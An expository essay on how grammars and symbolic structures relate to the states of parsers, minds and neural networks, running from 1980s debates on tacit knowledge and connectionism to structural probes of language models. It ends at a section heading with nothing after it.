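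On the indirect realizational reading, this parser realizes G′, and G correctly characterizes it. This claim would be empty without the restriction to simple translations. Berwick and Weinberg note that if the translation had no limit, any grammar could cover any other that generates the same strings, because the translation could do all the parsing.

The cover relation holds between two grammars, so it doesn't settle whether anything in the machine performs the translation. Berwick and Weinberg suppose that something does, because in their scheme the semantic rules apply to G's trees. Their machine would therefore output a coded description of G's tree, one rule number at a time, although none of the parser's states holds that tree. G would describe another machine equally well even if the translation were done only by a linguist and not by anything in the machine.

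Pairs like G and G′ are common. In the 1960s Susumu Kuno built a top-down parser for English at Harvard and compiled a list of ways to rewrite rules like rule 1. Anton Nijholt later proved that almost any context-free grammar (one whose rules each expand a single symbol, regardless of the symbols around it) has a cover in which every rule begins with a word.

The linguist Mark Steedman raised the main objection in 2000, in a passage that the philosopher David Pereplyotchik quotes in *The Psychological Reality of Syntactic Principles*. Children seem to learn a grammar by adding and changing individual rules. But changing one rule of a grammar does not usually correspond to changing one rule of its cover, so a child would typically have to recompile the whole cover. Steedman also doubts that such an arrangement could have evolved. Nobody can parse with the grammar itself or interpret the cover's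 output without the translation, so neither is useful until all three exist.

The first problem does not arise in the toy example. If a child adds the rule S → S *b* to G, the cover needs only one new rule, R → *b* R. In a larger grammar, where several rules together may lead back to S, adding one rule can change much more of the cover.

Berwick and Weinberg gave a reason to accept the extra machinery. Researchers who treat the grammar, the cover and the machine as separate assumptions can vary the machine first, then the cover, and change the grammar only if neither helps. This is good advice for researchers, but it doesn't show that speakers have two grammars. A listener may have only G′, and so have nothing to recompile. But it would then be puzzling if children learned in steps that matched the rules of G.

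### One hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans had already used patterns of learning to say what it is for a speaker to realize one theory rather than another. His 1981 example concerns a theory of meaning. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes a language with ten names (*a*, *b*, etc.) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, etc.). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* applies to bald people, then *Fa* means that John is bald.

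One theory of this language has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The axiom for *Fa* is that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. A second theory has 21 axioms. Ten specify what the names refer to, ten specify what the predicates apply to, and the last is that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to what its name refers to. The two theories agree on all 100 sentences, but the first lists the meaning of *Fa* as an axiom, while the second derives it in a few steps.

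Evans held that the two theories nevertheless attribute different causes to a speaker's understanding. Someone who tacitly knows the list has 100 separate states, each responsible for one sentence, while someone who tacitly knows the second theory has 20, one for each word. Two of these states help cause the speaker's reaction to any given sentence, and each of the 20 helps cause the reactions to ten sentences.

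These speakers should differ in how they learn the language and how they lose it. Suppose both have learned that *Fb* means that Harry is bald and that *Ga* means that John is happy. The speaker with a state for each word can understand *Fa* on first hearing it, but the one with a state for each sentence has to learn it separately. If an injury destroys the first speaker's state for *a*, that speaker loses all ten sentences about John, and if it also destroys the state for *F*, the total rises to 19. An injury could deprive the second speaker of *Fa* and leave the other 99 sentences intact.

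In the 1980s Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general condition that the causal structure of the speaker must mirror the derivational structure of the theory. If the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, the speaker must have one state that helps cause their understanding of all those sentences. A speaker with a state for each word doesn't realize the list, because the speaker's reactions to *Fa* and *Fb* have a common cause while the list derives their meanings from separate axioms. (Causal abstraction, a more recent way of comparing a neural network with a simpler model, has a similar requirement.) The condition suits the realizational reading because it pairs parts of the theory with causes in the speaker without requiring the causes to be axioms.

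Evans called these states tacit knowledge but didn't think they were beliefs. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous can use the belief in any number of ways. They might avoid the food, keep it from their family, serve it to an enemy or take a little every day to build up immunity. A rat that has been sick after eating the food just avoids it, so saying that the rat has a belief adds nothing to saying that it tends to avoid the food. The state for the name *a* is like the rat's. It helps the speaker understand sentences that contain *a*, and no change in the speaker's desires would give it another use.

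Wright's most serious objection is that patterns of learning and loss don't favour the 21 axioms over the 100. Someone could keep the list as the theory of what sentences mean and add a separate psychological claim that a single state underlies all ten sentences with *a*. That state would not have to correspond to an axiom about John. One reply is that the added psychology must also specify what the state contributes to each sentence if it is to explain why a speaker who hears *Fa* for the first time takes it to be about John. It would then contain much the same information as the axiom.

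Wright also noticed that the second theory has 21 axioms but Evans asks for only 20 states, so nothing in the speaker corresponds to the axiom that combines names with predicates. Evans's 20 states fit a third theory better. It has ten axioms for names and ten for predicates, and each predicate's axiom includes the rule for combining that predicate with a name.

Davies answered that the theories with 20 and 21 axioms differ in what happens when a speaker revises an axiom. Suppose speakers began to use every sentence to deny what it used to assert, so that *Fa* came to mean that John isn't bald. One change in a speaker could reverse all 100 sentences if a single state handles all the combining, but the speaker would need ten changes if each predicate has its own way of combining. One could in principle look for this small causal difference.

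A third objection is that the definitions are circular. Evans defines knowing a name partly by what the speaker does when they also know a predicate, and knowing a predicate partly by what they do when they also know a name. Wright concedes that this reflects how we ordinarily think about understanding words, but wants a better account of what each state does. The circularity is probably harmless, because one can define all 20 states together by their joint effects on the 100 sentences.

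Wright preferred to start from homing pigeons. To explain how they find their way home, one would first write a program that works out which way to fly from what a pigeon can sense, and then try to find out how the bird embodies the program's information. Nobody would suppose that the pigeon believes the program. On this approach, the states that embody the information needn't match the axioms one to one. Wright admits, however, that the approach urgently needs an account of what it means for a system to "embody" information. In *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), Alexander Miller argues that Wright's proposal presupposes the account that Evans and Davies gave, and defends Davies's mirror condition.

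### The information an algorithm uses

Christopher Peacocke, another philosopher, placed such information at what he called level 1.5, between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. As Mallory quotes him, a theory at this level "identifies the information drawn upon by an algorithm".

Evans's language shows the need for a level between the computational and the algorithmic. A speaker who uses the 21 axioms might look up the name first, the predicate first or both at once. These three algorithms draw on the same information, while a speaker who looks up whole sentences in a list of 100 draws on different information. All four procedures compute the same function, so the computational level doesn't separate the list from the axioms. The algorithmic level does, but it also separates the three procedures that use the axioms. Someone who wants to say only that a speaker's understanding depends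 on what each word means needs a level in between.

A grammar at level 1.5 is something a parser consults. The rule that a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun is an entry in a database, and the parser has its own operations for searching the database and keeping track of unfinished phrases. Mallory applies this to a parser that the linguist Edward Stabler designed for grammars with merge. Stabler's parser starts with the category of the whole sentence and keeps a queue of predictions about what that sentence contains. Each word comes with a list of features that determine what it can combine with. Merge helped linguists work out these lists, which contain the features words would need if merge built the sentence, but the parser needs only the lists and never performs merge.

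This would explain how a theory of merge could be informative about listeners even if nothing in their heads performs merge. But Mallory objects that if nobody runs the structure-building procedure, it is unclear why words should have features that suit it rather than features that make parsing most efficient. The linguist Ruth Kempson's programme of *Dynamic Syntax* posits features of the second kind. One could reply that people also speak and judge sentences, and that features which serve only the parser might be useless for those tasks. But this reply assumes that parsing, speaking and judging all use the same store of information, which is an empirical claim.

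It is also hard to say when an algorithm draws on information at all. A cash register that carries 1 whenever a column adds up to 10 or more may contain no record of that rule. Its gears may simply be arranged so that the carry happens. In that case, it is unclear whether its algorithm draws on the rule or only conforms to it.

### Rules without representations

Stabler had raised this question in 1983, long before he designed the parser. Defenders of Chomsky often appealed to computers, which can store a grammar in memory and use it to control what they do. Stabler agreed that a machine could work this way, but argued that the evidence did not show that people do. A theory of what a system computes never entails a particular procedure, and a device can be wired to carry out a procedure without storing a description of it. He therefore doubted that speakers represent their grammar, without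 questioning whether the grammar is correct.

Psychologists and linguists replied in commentaries on Stabler's article. John Morton, in *On levels*, agreed that the terms of a grammar needn't relate directly to the components of the language processor. Thomas Roeper complained of an "excessive affection for the computer metaphor". He thought that one can find unintended physical versions of any young science whose definitions are still open, and that linguists reasonably expect a natural fit between grammars and the brain to emerge. Roeper's argument is a reason to keep looking, but not the evidence that Stabler found missing.

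A third commentator gave a better argument. An arcade machine that plays Pac-Man can't play Asteroids unless somebody alters its circuits, but people speak thousands of languages with brains that presumably differ very little. The commentator compared people to a home video system that plays many games, but only those on its own cartridges. The principles common to all languages would be part of the console, and each child would acquire a cartridge. Differences between languages do show that something in the brain must change as a child learns. But that could be the wiring itself, and then no part of the brain would need to read a stored grammar.

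Twenty years later Michael Devitt drew these distinctions more carefully, in a chapter of Barber's *Epistemology of Language* (2003). A system *represents* a rule if it contains a statement of the rule, as a computer's memory may contain a program. It merely *embodies* a rule if it operates according to the rule but contains no statement of it, as a simple mechanical calculator does with rules of arithmetic.

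Devitt also describes a third, weaker relation, in which a process only has to *respect* a rule by producing results that conform to it. Some rules define a correct product, while others govern the process that makes it. The rule that a bishop moves diagonally defines legal moves in chess. A player can respect it by making legal moves, without inferring "this moves diagonally" from "this is a bishop".

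Bees provide the clearest case. A bee returning from a distant food source dances on the honeycomb, and part of the dance is a straight run. The angle between this run and the vertical equals the angle, seen from the hive, between the food and the point on the horizon below the sun. Scientists worked out this rule decades ago, but when Devitt wrote they still didn't know what happens inside the bee. The bee must have some process that respects the rule, but it doesn't follow that the bee represents the two angles, or even that its nervous system embodies a calculation with them.

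Devitt thinks the same is true of grammars. A grammar is a theory of sentences, and a competent speaker must have some process that respects it, but it is an open question whether the speaker also embodies or represents the grammar's rules. Respecting a rule is compatible with the indirect realizational reading, on which the process realizes something else. The relation is also very weak, since speakers who learned Evans's language as a list of 100 sentences would respect the axioms for individual words just as well as speakers who learned it word by word.

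*The Psychological Reality of Syntactic Principles* quotes a later passage in which Devitt puts the burden of proof on those who believe in represented rules. He says they need more than evidence that a rule governs some process, because the rule might be built in without being represented, and he finds "a striking lack" of the further evidence.

Pereplyotchik (2011), in *Psychological and Computational Models of Language Comprehension*, tries to meet this demand in two steps. The first is to show that people represent the syntactic structure of the sentences they hear or read. In one experiment, electrodes recorded participants' electrical brain activity as they read *The man admired Don's of sketch the landscape*, whose words are out of order. The recordings differed from those for a normal sentence about 125 milliseconds after "of" appeared. *Don's headache of the landscape*, where the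 problem is the meaning, produced a different response after about 400 milliseconds.

In another experiment, people who had read aloud the sentence *IBM moved a bigger computer to the Sears store* were later more likely to describe a picture of a gift with a phrase like "gave a toy to Oliver" than with "gave Oliver a toy". The IBM sentence and "gave a toy to Oliver" share a structure but differ in almost all their words, and "to" introduces a place in the first and a recipient in the second. This is hard to explain unless people keep some record of the structure.

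The second step is to show that the processes that build these structures draw on represented rules. Pereplyotchik surveys parsing models that could plausibly describe people and argues that they all do this. The evidence for this step is weaker. People could represent the structure of a sentence without representing the rules for building it, as a calculator can display a sum without containing a statement of how to add. In a later chapter, Pereplyotchik discusses augmented transition networks, parsers in which grammatical rules can take the form of dispositions. Programmers usually store these networks as data, but he warns that this may only reflect what programmers find convenient, and that we can't infer anything about the brain from it.

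Pereplyotchik also argues that a parser can use a rule "as data" even if it represents the rule only implicitly. If implicit representation requires only a state with the right causal role, as in Evans's account, then part of the dispute with Devitt is about what "represent" means. The two sides would still disagree about whether parsers need to store rules explicitly, a question Stabler raised in 1983.

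### One object at two levels

In *Theoretical validity and psychological reality of the grammatical code* (2010), the linguists Ad Neeleman and Hans van de Koot argue that a theory of grammar and a theory of how people process language describe the same object at different levels. They reject the assumption that the grammar and the parser are separate things, and the idea that the grammar is a store of knowledge that speakers and listeners consult. Similarly, the theory of addition is a more abstract description of what a cash register does, not something the register uses to add.

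On this view, the grammar expresses constraints on the design of the language system that hold whatever procedures the system uses. For example, a grammar might say that phrases always have exactly two immediate parts. A parser could use this constraint as a filter, building all sorts of structures and then throwing out those with three parts. Or it could be designed to only ever join two things. The second parser has fewer candidates to build and check, and it has no separate grammar to consult. This is one way *Theoretical validity and psychological reality of the grammatical code* can appeal to efficiency to support its view.

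Mallory objects that grammars would make poor descriptions of parsers. A grammar's steps come in a different order from a listener's, and they start from words whose grammatical features are already given. Someone who hears *The student found in the classroom was asleep* may at first take "found" to be the main verb, and has to go back on hearing "was". This mistake can't occur in a grammar's derivation, because "found" is marked as a participle from the start.

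A defender can reply that a more abstract description is allowed to omit the order of the steps. The theory of addition doesn't specify which column to add first, and that doesn't make it a worse description of the register. But the register's total doesn't depend on how it is derived, whereas linguists define many constraints by what happens at some step of a derivation. If the description omits the steps, someone has to restate those constraints without them. If only a list of permitted structures remains, the claim that grammar and parser describe one object comes close to Devitt's claim that the parser respects the grammar.

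Another reply is to change the theory so that the orders agree. Amy Weinberg had argued with Berwick in 1983 that a parser need not follow the grammar closely. According to *The Psychological Reality of Syntactic Principles*, she later argued that parsing is "the incremental satisfaction of grammatical constraints", where the constraints come from grammars that use merge. The listener applies these constraints as the words arrive. The proposal predicts which sentences will mislead people, and some of these predictions depend on the verb. For example, *The butter melted in the pan was burnt* causes little difficulty, while *The horse raced past the barn fell* is notoriously hard, although both tempt the reader to take the first verb as the main one.

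## How a vector can carry a symbolic structure: the connectionist debate from 1988

The 1980s proposals about grammars concerned people, and nobody could inspect people's internal states closely enough to test the proposals. Connectionists, who build neural networks as models of the mind, can read every activation in their models. But it was unclear whether a list of activations could have parts arranged in a structure, as a sentence or a formula does. In 1988, two critics argued that either answer would count against connectionism.

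### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), compared two simple machines that infer A from A&B. One is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites one labelled "A". The other, which they call *Classical*, writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there, it writes P. The same rule lets the tape machine infer "(A or B or C)" from "(A or B or C)&(D or E or F)", because it applies to any expression of that form. The network would need two more nodes and another connection to make this inference.

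The expression "A&B" on the tape contains "A" as a part, but the node labelled "A&B" does not contain the node labelled "A". Only its label contains "A", and labels have no effect on the network. Someone could swap them all and activity would spread exactly as before. Distributing each node over many units doesn't give it constituents either, because Fodor and Pylyshyn count part of a pattern as a *constituent* only if it is itself a representation, and a single unit may represent nothing.

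Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma starts from the claim that thought is *systematic*: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In a Classical system, the two abilities come together because the thoughts have the same constituents and the same rule combines them. A network without constituents might be capable of one thought and not the other, so it wouldn't explain why people can think both. A network with constituents, and processes that respond to them, can explain systematicity, but only by implementing a Classical system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. Nobody doubted that networks could implement such a system. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had written that simple units can perform all the operations of a Turing machine, an idealized digital computer, apart from the limits of finite hardware.

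Fodor and Pylyshyn required a mapping from formulas to brain states, rather than treating a brain state as itself a formula. The mapping assigns a physical state to each simple symbol and a physical relation to each way of combining symbols. Whatever relation joins the states for A and B in "A&B" must also join the states for A&B and C in "(A&B)&C". (They note that Stabler had called this a "realization mapping" in 1983.) The realizational reading requires this kind of mapping. Fodor and Pylyshyn also required that the physical properties that encode the structure be the ones that make the system behave as it does.

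### Numbers underneath the symbols

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected both the idea that networks merely implement symbolic programs and the idea that psychology can do without symbols. In the networks Smolensky had in mind, a concept that a symbolic theory represents with one symbol corresponds to the activities of many units, or *subsymbols*. Nothing operates on the symbol as a whole. These networks use many much smaller numerical operations to do what a symbolic program does in one step, such as fetching an item from memory.

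Smolensky describes these operations as satisfying *soft constraints*. A positive connection between two units favours states in which both are active, a negative one counts against them, and the network settles on a state that fits all the connections reasonably well. The network can behave as if it were following a strict rule, but it will sometimes break the rule because the rule does not produce the behaviour. This gives a different reading of Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, in which the rules describe competence and the same numerical process produces both correct answers and errors.

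This is a version of the indirect realizational reading. The states realize a numerical process, and the symbolic theory describes it approximately, as an ellipse describes the orbit of Mars. Smolensky wrote that it was "far from clear" whether connectionist models had enough computational power for high-level tasks. One gap was that nobody had a general method for representing a sentence or a tree without giving each position a separate part of the network.

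### A sequence in four cells

NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time, using a separate group of units for each letter position. Each group worked like a register in a computer. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) wanted to spread the representation of each position over many units too, as networks already did for the items that filled the positions.

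Smolensky's method, the *tensor product representation*, treats a structure as a set of *fillers* in *roles*. In the sequence AB, A fills the role "first" and B fills the role "second". Each filler and each role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every component of the filler's vector by every component of the role's vector, an operation written ⊗. One then adds up the bindings:

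AB = A ⊗ first + B ⊗ second

Let A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), first = (1, 0) and second = (1, 1). Each binding is then a two-by-two grid of numbers, with a row for each component of the filler and a column for each component of the role. In a network, each number is the activation of one unit.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ⊗ first | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B ⊗ second | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **AB** (sum) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
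| B ⊗ first | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A ⊗ second | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **BA** (sum) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Multiplying each row of AB by (1, −1) and adding the products gives the first letter. The top row gives (1 × 1) + (0 × −1) = 1 and the bottom row gives (1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is A. Using (0, 1) instead gives the second letter, (0, 1), which is B. This works because (1, −1) yields 1 when multiplied by the role "first" and 0 when multiplied by the role "second", so it keeps the first letter and cancels the second. The vector (0, 1) keeps the second letter and cancels the first. Applied to BA, the same two vectors give B and then A.

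No single cell stands for the letter A or the first position. The top-left cell, for example, only counts the As in the sequence, wherever they are. The right column happens to hold the second letter, but the left column is the sum of the two letters, so it is (1, 1) for both AB and BA. Neither column alone holds the first letter, but one can recover it exactly by subtracting the right column from the left.

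Exact recovery requires the role vectors to be *linearly independent*, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, so a network needs at least as many role units as it has roles. Adding whole sequences together can also make different sets of sequences indistinguishable. If a network stored AA and BB by adding their squares, both rows would be (2, 1), and storing AB and BA would give the same result. Smolensky points out that sets of strings like these share so many bindings that no choice of vectors avoids the problem.

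A filler can also be a structure in its own right, which makes it possible to encode trees. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, a dissertation on honeybee navigation that takes Fodor and Pylyshyn's side, uses the thought that Andy loves Betty as an example. With one role for left branches and another for right branches, its vector is:

loves ⊗ left + (Andy ⊗ left + Betty ⊗ right) ⊗ right

Swapping "Andy" and "Betty" gives the thought that Betty loves Andy, using the same vectors and operations, which is how Smolensky explains systematicity. Each level of nesting requires more components, so *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (Smolensky, 2012) states the general result for a space with infinitely many dimensions. A real network has finitely many units, so it can hold trees exactly only up to some size. Researchers have since tested whether trained language models use such a code.

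Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, objected that systematicity doesn't follow from connectionism, whereas they thought it did follow from the Classical picture. They agreed that Smolensky could wire a network that can represent *aRb* (*a* stands in relation *R* to *b*) if and only if it can represent *bRa*, but noted that one could just as well wire a network that can represent *aRb* if and only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that this objection applies to connectionism in general, which covers almost any design with many simple units, but that a network that builds all its representations from fillers and roles has to be systematic. This seems right. Classicists also have to assume something about which grammar the mind has, since a Classical machine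 could have a grammar in which "John" occurs only as a subject.

### What the four numbers are

Fodor and McLaughlin also object that a vector has no unique decomposition. For example, the four activations in the square for AB, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), would carry the sequence CB in another network that uses (1, 0) for "first", (0, 1) for "second", and (1, 1) for a letter C.

This is a serious problem for the identity reading, because if the activations simply were the sequence AB, they would be AB in both networks. The realizational reading can accept the example because it includes the mapping in its claim, but something has to make one mapping the right one for a given network. Guarini answers that the wiring does this, and that Classical machines also depend on their wiring. A machine could divide "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill" unless it was built to treat spaces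 as boundaries. Similarly, the four activations carry AB if the connections that lead from them treat the difference between the columns as the first letter. This is a good answer for a network that someone designed, but nobody chose the roles in a trained network, so researchers have to discover them.

Smolensky's wording varied. In a 1992 paper, Smolensky wrote that mental representations are patterns of activity at a lower level and that "these same representations constitute symbolic structures" at a higher level. Tetzlaff notes that by 1995 Smolensky variously described vectors as being, realizing and representing symbol structures. The 2012 paper uses the term "realization mapping". Realization is the best of the three descriptions for the example of AB, where the mapping is explicit and other vectors would have worked equally well.

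### Causes that are not parts

The realizational reading needs a mapping from structures to states, and it also needs the causes to correspond. The two sides disagreed most sharply about the causes. By Fodor and McLaughlin's definition, one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. For example, one can't write "Jack loves Jill" without writing "Jack". But a network can hold the square for AB while the pattern for A occurs nowhere on its filler units. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that because the constituents of such a vector aren't present, they can't cause anything.

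Suppose a network has to turn AB into BA. A Classical program might copy out the two letters and write them back in reverse order. The network can do it in one step by keeping the left column and replacing the right column with the left minus the right. For AB, the columns are (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the new columns are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which represent BA.

In Tetzlaff's general version of this example, one finds the right connection weights by reasoning as if the network extracted each letter, bound it to the other role and added the results. The algebra combines these operations into a single set of weights, and the network never performs them one by one.

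Both sides can accept this description. Smolensky takes it to show that the constituents are indispensable, because without them nobody could explain why these weights reverse every sequence. Tetzlaff agrees that they are indispensable to the mathematics but denies that this makes them causes. A causal explanation says that one event brings about another, and the explanation of the weights never requires the pattern for A to occur. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, thought that explaining anything "acausally", by trees that the vectors merely encode, sounded like the offer of a free lunch.

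Smolensky compared such a vector to a musical chord. The sound waves of the notes add up to one complicated wave, but each note still has its own effects, and a listener can pick it out. Tetzlaff replies that the waves of the separate notes really are present in the chord, because waves pass through each other unchanged. But a network can be in the state for AB even if the pattern for A has never occurred in it. Tetzlaff adds that if the analogy held, it would prove too much, because the constituents would then occur whenever the whole vector did, as Fodor and McLaughlin's definition requires. By the same reasoning, the separate steps of extracting and binding would be present in the weights, and the network would implement a Classical machine after all.

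Other defenders of connectionism attribute the effects to the *fact* that the vector has a certain constituent. In the network that reverses sequences, the fact that A comes first is a fact about the difference between two columns. A difference can be a cause without being a part of anything. For example, a difference in air pressure drives the wind, but no portion of the air is that difference. In the network, changing the input from AB to BB, by changing the two cells in the left column, would change the second letter of the output from A to B. The first letter of the input is therefore a cause of the second letter of the output, by the ordinary standard that a cause makes a difference to its effect.

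So Fodor and McLaughlin ask for too much if they require a constituent to be present as a separate part before it can affect what the network does. But a constituent can be recoverable from the state and still have no effect. If the rest of the network used only the right column, a researcher could still recover the first letter with perfect accuracy, even though that letter would make no difference to what the network did.

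### What counts as implementing a symbolic system

Defenders of Smolensky also have to answer the other side of the dilemma, the charge that a network with structured representations merely implements a symbolic theory. Guarini takes this to mean that the symbolic theory gives a complete and precise algorithm for what the system does. A Pascal program gives such an algorithm for a computer, as long as the hardware has no faults. In Smolensky's networks, only the equations for individual units give one, even if every unit works perfectly. Fodor and McLaughlin replied that lower-level theories are often more precise, as quantum mechanics is compared with chemistry, and that this doesn't discredit the higher level. Guarini accepts this, but it doesn't show that the higher level has a complete algorithm for the lower one to implement.

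The 2012 paper makes the related claim that "symbolic functions are computed, but not by symbolic computation". The network that turns AB into BA is a small example. It computes a function on sequences exactly, not approximately as in Smolensky's 1988 account. But its one step is a subtraction of columns, and no rule for moving letters describes what happens between input and output. The realizational reading therefore fits the network's representations, while the indirect reading fits its process.

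The philosopher Murat Aydede concluded instead that a network with tensor products could have a new kind of "language of thought", the system of mental symbols that Classical theories posit. *Language of Thought* (1997) starts from the two conditions that Fodor and Pylyshyn had used to define such a system. Its representations must have a combinatorial syntax and semantics, and its processes must be causally sensitive to that syntax. Neither condition mentions *concatenation*, the placing of constituents next to each other as in a written sentence. Aydede argues that a network that meets both conditions has a language of thought, however it physically realizes the constituents, because the hypothesis concerns the cognitive level.

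This put Aydede at odds with both sides. The connectionist Tim van Gelder had argued that the real contrast was in how a system implements compositional structure, and Fodor and McLaughlin had made physical presence part of their definition. According to Aydede, they did little to support this requirement beyond asking, rhetorically, how else a process could be sensitive to structure. Aydede claims only that nobody had shown that a network can't meet the second condition, not that any existing network does.

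Changing the AB example supports Aydede's view. If the role "second" is (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), the columns of the square are A and B, which Fodor and McLaughlin would count as constituents. With the original roles, neither column is the first letter, but a fixed conversion turns every square in one code into the matching square in the other. It would be strange if one network had a language of thought and the other lacked it when only this conversion separates them. A Classicist could point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted the relation between part and whole to correspond to a physical relation in the brain, but they asked only for *some* physical relation, which needn't be spatial. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* observes that the parts of a spoken sentence follow one another in time.

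Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, objects to treating the machinery as mere implementation. Piccinini adds a level between algorithms and hardware called *computational architecture*, the organized components that process representations, such as a computer's processor and memory. This restores the extra level from Marr's 1976 scheme. An algorithm can run only on an architecture that suits it, so evidence about neurons is also evidence about which algorithms a brain could be running.

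On Piccinini's definition, a Classical language of thought needs an architecture that works with digits, which are discrete states of finitely many types that the system can reliably distinguish and string together in a definite order. Piccinini argues that brains have no such architecture. Neural activity is typically graded even when people sort things into sharp categories, such as distinct colours in a continuous spectrum. The claim that neurons merely implement a Classical system therefore assumes an architecture that, on this evidence, brains lack. Piccinini concludes that if the brain has a language of thought, it is a *Nonclassical* one, whose representations resemble language but are not digital. In correspondence with Piccinini in 2005, Fodor agreed that neural processes seem not to be digital, but concluded that they were therefore not computations.

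The objection depends on the requirement of digits. Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions don't state that requirement, and Piccinini says that Classical theorists usually leave it implicit. Someone who follows Aydede could accept everything Piccinini says about neurons and still hold that the brain meets both conditions. But they couldn't assume, before looking at the brain, that it runs an algorithm that handles one discrete symbol at a time.

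The same caution applies to language models, even though they run on digital chips. The digits in a model's state encode activations such as 0.15164, not the words of a thought, so running on a digital chip doesn't show that the network has a Classical architecture.

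## Reading syntax trees out of language models with probes, 2018 to 2026

Someone who builds a tensor product representation knows in advance how it encodes structure, but researchers have to discover whether and how a trained language model's states encode syntax. Since 2018 their main tool has been the *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's states.

To probe for parts of speech, for example, a researcher takes sentences in which linguists have labelled every noun and verb, runs them through the language model, and saves the vector for each word. The probe learns to predict the labels from the vectors, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. If it still labels most words correctly, the vectors for nouns must differ systematically from those for verbs. According to *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026),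 a systematic review, 85% of probing studies report recovering syntactic information, though the figure may be too high if researchers publish successes more often than failures.

### From distances to a tree

Unlike a part of speech, which belongs to one word, a tree relates all the words of a sentence. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the *structural probe*, a way to probe for trees. They used *dependency trees*, which link each word directly to the word it depends on, its *head*, and have no nodes for phrases. In *dogs chase cats*, both nouns depend on the verb, so the tree has two edges, dogs–chase and chase–cats. "Dogs" is one edge away from "chase" and two edges away from "cats".

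The structural probe is a linear map, B, a grid of learned numbers that typically turns a vector with hundreds of components into one with 64. If h_i and h_j are the model's states for words i and j, training looks for a B such that

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ the number of edges between words i and j

The probe computes the left side by subtracting one state from the other, applying B, and summing the squares of the result's components. Training adjusts B to minimize the average error over all pairs of words.

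The squaring matters because ordinary distances cannot represent some trees. If a verb has three dependents, each should be at distance 1 from the verb and distance 2 from the other two. With ordinary distances, every pair of dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three. With squared distances, the three edges only have to be at right angles, since Pythagoras's theorem then gives a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 between any two dependents.

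Suppose a model has three units, and its states are (3, 1, 7) for "dogs", (2, 1, 4) for "chase" and (2, 2, 9) for "cats". Let B keep only the first two components.

| Pair | Difference between states | After B | Squared length | Edges in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dogs, chase | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| chase, cats | (0, −1, −5) | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | (1, −1, −2) | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |

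The probe outputs three numbers that match the tree exactly, but it doesn't output the tree itself. To get the tree, the analyst runs a separate algorithm that goes through the pairs of words from closest to farthest and links each pair unless earlier links already connect it. Here it links "chase" to each noun and then stops. Without B, the squared distances would be 10, 26 and 6, and the algorithm would wrongly link "dogs" to both other words.

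The algorithm returns a tree whatever numbers it receives, even random ones, so the usual score is the proportion of the correct edges that the tree contains. A randomly guessed tree contains, on average, two thirds of the correct edges for a three-word sentence, but only a tenth for a twenty-word sentence.

This score doesn't depend on the direction of the edges or the type of relation. *Cats chase dogs* has the same two edges as *dogs chase cats*, so a perfect score doesn't show that the states distinguish the chaser from the chased. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) also use a *polar probe*, which predicts the direction and type of each edge from the angle between the words' vectors.

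### Four claims that a good score might support

Researchers use good probe scores to support claims of very different strength: that the states contain information about the tree, that they encode this information in a simple form, that the model uses it, and that the state is a tree.

Showing that the tree is present requires the least evidence. The probe has to succeed on new sentences and beat simple baselines, such as linking every word to its neighbour, which already gets *dogs chase cats* right. But presence is a weak claim, because anyone who knows English can work out the tree from the words. Any state that preserves the words and their order therefore contains the information, as does a sound recording of the sentence.

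The claim about simple form is stronger, and depends on how much the probe could have learned during its own training. A large enough probe could learn to parse, in which case its success would reveal little about how the states are organized. Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this problem. In a control task, each word gets a fixed, arbitrary label, such as 7 for "dog" and 3 for "cat". The language model's states can't be organized around labels the researchers made up, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. A probe is *selective* if it does much better on the real task than on the control task. If it scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on arbitrary labels, the 97% is weak evidence that the states are organized by part of speech. Linear probes tend to be selective because they can't memorize much.

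Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, because information can be recoverable from a state without having any effect. To get evidence of use, researchers need interventions, in which they change the encoded information and check whether the model's output changes accordingly.

No score could show that the state is a tree. In the example, the state is nine activations, and the tree appears only after the analyst applies B and runs an algorithm. The probe and the algorithm supply the mapping that the realizational reading needs, but training a probe doesn't test whether the causes and effects of the states match the relations in the tree.

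### What misleads the probes

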